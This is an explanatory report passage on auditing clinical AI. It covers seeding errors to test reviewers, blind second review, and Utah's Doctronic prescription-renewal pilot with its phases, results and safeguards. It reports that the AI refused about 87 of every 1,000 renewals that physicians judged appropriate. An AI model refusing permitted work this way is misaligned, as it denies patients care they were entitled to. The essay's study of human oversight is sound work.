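Model updates limit what an audit can show, because the count of checked drafts restarts with each update. A clinic that checks 250 drafts a month can bring the bound down to 0.3% in four months. If the vendor updates the model every two months, the count can't exceed 500 and the bound stays at or above 0.6%.

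A clinic can spot new faults quickly by running the new version on messages it has already audited and reading only the drafts that changed. It still needs a fresh sample, because old messages can't contain questions that patients have only just begun to ask. It also needs a new audit when the tool's connections change, such as when the tool loses access to the medication list.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

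Auditors can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue. Airports have long used a similar method, threat image projection. The software in an X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message explains that the threat was fictional. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message tells them that they missed it.

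In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether these results can measure individual screeners. They recommended pooling a lot of data for each person and using a large, representative library of threats. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. At one seeded error per 100 drafts, a physician who reviews 100 drafts a day would need about five months to see 100 seeded errors, but a clinic can measure a whole team much sooner.

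Evans and colleagues' mammogram experiment was in effect a seeding program too. Radiologists unknowingly read 50 extra cancers during their ordinary work.

The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. A misspelled drug name is easy to plant but also fairly easy to spot, whereas the ibuprofen reply is dangerous because of what it leaves out. The best source is probably real errors that got past the clinic's own reviewers, with the details changed.

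Seeding also makes errors more common in the queue. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, adding one seeded error per 100 drafts doubles the number of errors a reviewer sees. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers may then catch a larger share of the real errors. That is welcome, but the measured catch rate holds only while the seeding continues.

The most serious hazard is that a seeded error reaches a patient. The software therefore has to block seeded drafts whatever the reviewer presses. It should block them by default, so that a software fault stops the message instead of releasing it. The reviewer needs to learn about the test immediately after deciding, or a physician might phone a patient about a problem that doesn't exist. If the clinic altered the draft reply to a real message, the original draft has to go back into the queue, because the patient is still waiting for an answer.

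These precautions work when a reviewer approves drafts before they take effect. When a reviewer supervises live conversations, a planted error would reach the patient, so the clinic would have to use actors or recorded chats.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests if the invented patients have no history, the errors always arrive early in the week, or colleagues discuss the cases in a small test library. The catch rate would then look excellent even though reviewers were missing real errors. Linking the results to pay or discipline would make this more likely. It would also encourage reviewers to flag anything slightly odd, so a clinic should count false alarms as well as catches.

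### A second reviewer who doesn't know the answer

A blind second review can uncover mistakes that nobody thought to plant as seeded errors. A second clinician decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and preferably before seeing the AI's draft. The compulsory 10% recheck in cytology is weaker in this respect, because the rechecker knows that a colleague has called the slide negative.

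Two independent reviews also let an auditor estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 drafts. The first finds 30 real errors, the second finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 12 of the second's 20, a catch rate of about 60%. If 30 errors are 60% of the total, the total is about 50. Together the reviewers found 38, so they both missed about 12. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in the next catch.

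The method underestimates the total number of errors if some are hard for everyone to see. It also fails if both reviewers read the same persuasive draft and miss the same errors, which is a good reason to hide the draft from the second reviewer.

Time per decision and override rates are easier to collect, but they are hard to interpret when reviewers handle different kinds of drafts. A clinic can fix that by having software assign drafts at random. If one physician then changes 30 of 500 drafts and another changes five of 500, the gap is far too large to come from chance or from differences between their drafts. The second physician may be careless or the first too fussy, and blind second reviews of some of each physician's drafts would help show which.

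Average review times can mislead. A physician who spends five minutes on each of ten drafts and four seconds on each of the other 90 averages 34 seconds per draft. Auditors would learn more from the share of approvals made in less time than it takes to open the chart.

Published accounts seem to say little about how clinicians oversee AI once it is in use. According to a November 2026 report, none of 12 clinical AI deployments described formal, ongoing oversight by clinicians. Some may have had oversight without describing it, and the sample is small. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random, as many as 22% of all deployments could describe such oversight.

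### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

Doctronic is a US company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for people in Utah. Patients prove their identity, send a photo of the pill bottle or label, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system also looks up their prescriptions in a national pharmacy database. The AI may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

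Accounts of the human review conflict, but the contract is clear. It is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". Part 3C of its Schedule B sets out three phases:

| Phase | Who it covers | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every AI decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
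| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample in the second phase, but under the contract, sampling begins in the third.

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, which differs from the signed text but is close to the current rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since amended the agreement so that each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the contract sets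 it as a number of patients. The two counts can differ a lot because, as Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, many people come back for a second or third prescription.

The amendment is an improvement. Under the old rule, a group of drugs that made up a tenth of 250 prescriptions would have had only 25 reviews. Even if all 25 had no serious errors, the rate of serious errors in that group could have been as high as 11%. With 250 reviews and no serious errors, the upper bound is 1.2%.

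A weakness of the contract is that it lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a pass mark for any of them. Doctronic's monthly reports must include those agreement rates, but they don't have to include how long physicians spend on a case or how many known errors they catch. Part 3C also doesn't require the system to return to an earlier phase when the model changes, although the same schedule provides for regular updates.

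### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI declined the remaining 28% of requests and referred them to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of those refusals and called the rest too cautious.

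For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither agreed | 22 |
| AI refused, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI refused, physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

The AI was too cautious about four times as often as it recommended a renewal that neither physician supported. A new system should err toward caution, and the state said it was in no hurry to make this one less cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would require a new audit, because the 22 doubtful renewals per 1,000 came from the more cautious version.

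The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician saw only the recommendations that the first had questioned. The second opinion could raise the approval rate above 91% but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the 655 approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, the audit would have had 33 more disputed cases. Without those readings, nobody can estimate how many errors both physicians would have missed.

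The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging a recommendation the AI had already made. They didn't approve everything, and they had a professional reason to be careful because a physician's name goes on each prescription. But they worked for a company that needs high agreement to move to the next phase, and a high agreement rate could mean either that the AI is accurate or that reviewers miss its errors.

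A more basic limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A patient may not mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, and a pharmacy database doesn't record it. The AI and both physicians could then agree on a renewal that the patient's own doctor would refuse. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That suggests the AI's judgment is about as good as a physician's when both have the same facts, but it doesn't test whether those facts are complete.

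Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it had 200 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals, and the true agreement rate could be between about 85% and 95%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of the pilot, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but the company made those ratings itself, and a patient who ends up in an emergency room may never connect the visit with a prescription renewal.

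### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

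The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It mainly argues that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician still reviewed every refill. That is a fair reason to think patients were safer in the first phase than they would be later, but the state assumed that the review worked.

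Others also wanted outside evidence. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes a commentary by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, who thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis" but noted that it had no plans for an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe.

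The state has since begun an independent review and formed a working group with the board. The review would be most useful if the evaluators drew their own random sample, obtained the patients' full records and made their decisions before seeing the AI's.

### The safeguards proposed in May

The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, addresses missing information and acknowledges that health records matter most in the long-term treatment that Doctronic handles. But the office decided not to require access to them, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note why when they decline.

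The memorandum also proposed rules for particular drugs:

- Doctronic would drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, planned procedures and new use of drugs such as aspirin or ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician.
- Patients on those three drugs would also see a physician at around 90 days and need current lab results.
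- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids by itself.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These rules are sensible, and the screening questions cover the dangerous combination in the ibuprofen example. But the rules are hard to reconcile with the office's reason for not requiring health records. The office argued that the list of permitted drugs already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but then proposed lab tests for four drugs on the list.

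The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the clause removed and the cap lifted for renewal decisions.

Doctronic has adopted at least some of this. By October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, as removed. The State of Utah slides list clearer liability terms and better access to records among the changes to the pilot.

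It is still somewhat unclear who is responsible. The office tells the public that a licensed physician's name is on every refill and that the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched". Yet under the signed agreement, the state won't enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician who only lends their name to the AI's renewals and has no contact with the patient, although patients can still sue. In the later phases, most prescriptions could carry the name of a physician who has never read them.

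### Utah's other pilots

The Utah Department of Commerce has brought in outside evaluators for its AI pilots. By October 2026, Utah had approved several more of them. Bruce (2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*) names Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Legion and August AI handle refills, Nolla's system can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness offers physical therapy exercises.

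Some of these agreements set pass marks, unlike Doctronic's. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed that test, although Legion's narrower list of drugs may make agreement easier.

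A pass mark for agreement rewards physicians for approving everything. Legion passes only if physicians disagree with its AI on at most four of the first 250 requests, so a physician who looks hard for problems could keep the company from passing. A fairer test would add seeded errors and require the physicians to catch a minimum share of them before their agreement counted.

The rules for pilots that diagnose and treat are stricter. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly retrospective reviews only if agreement reaches 95% and the AI has missed none of its mandatory stopping points, such as pregnancy, in hundreds of cases. After that, physicians check at least 10% of cases a month, plus every reported injury or disagreement. A severe injury or critical system failure brings back full review. If the two physicians decide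 independently, Utah could use the overlap between their objections to estimate how many errors both miss.

### What Utah's phases can establish

If physicians find no serious error in Doctronic's first 250 patients, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. If they also find none in the next 1,000, the bound for that group is 0.3%, and the bound for both groups together is 0.24%, provided the system hasn't changed in between. At 100,000 renewals a year, an error rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious errors. If the physicians catch only a third of serious errors, that number rises to 720.

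Even these bounds are optimistic, because the first patients to try a new service aren't a random sample of those who come later. Early users may be younger or more comfortable with technology, and may give the chatbot better answers.

The monthly sample in the third phase adds evidence slowly. Suppose Doctronic processes 10,000 renewals a month and physicians check 5% to 10% of them. If they found no serious errors in a month, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.6% for the smaller sample and 0.3% for the larger. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000 would take two and a half years of error-free samples at 10% and five years at 5%, with no major update to the AI during that time. Utah can get more from the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of renewals for drugs such as apixaban and a smaller share for allergy pills.

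In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Oskowitz imagines physicians managing thousands more patients than they can today. A physician who reads 100 cases a day would cover 1,000 renewals if 10% were sampled, or 2,000 if 5% were. The physician would have nearly five minutes for each case, enough for a proper check. But no physician would read the other 900 to 1,900 renewals each day, and only a pharmacist, the patient or the software could catch a serious error in them.
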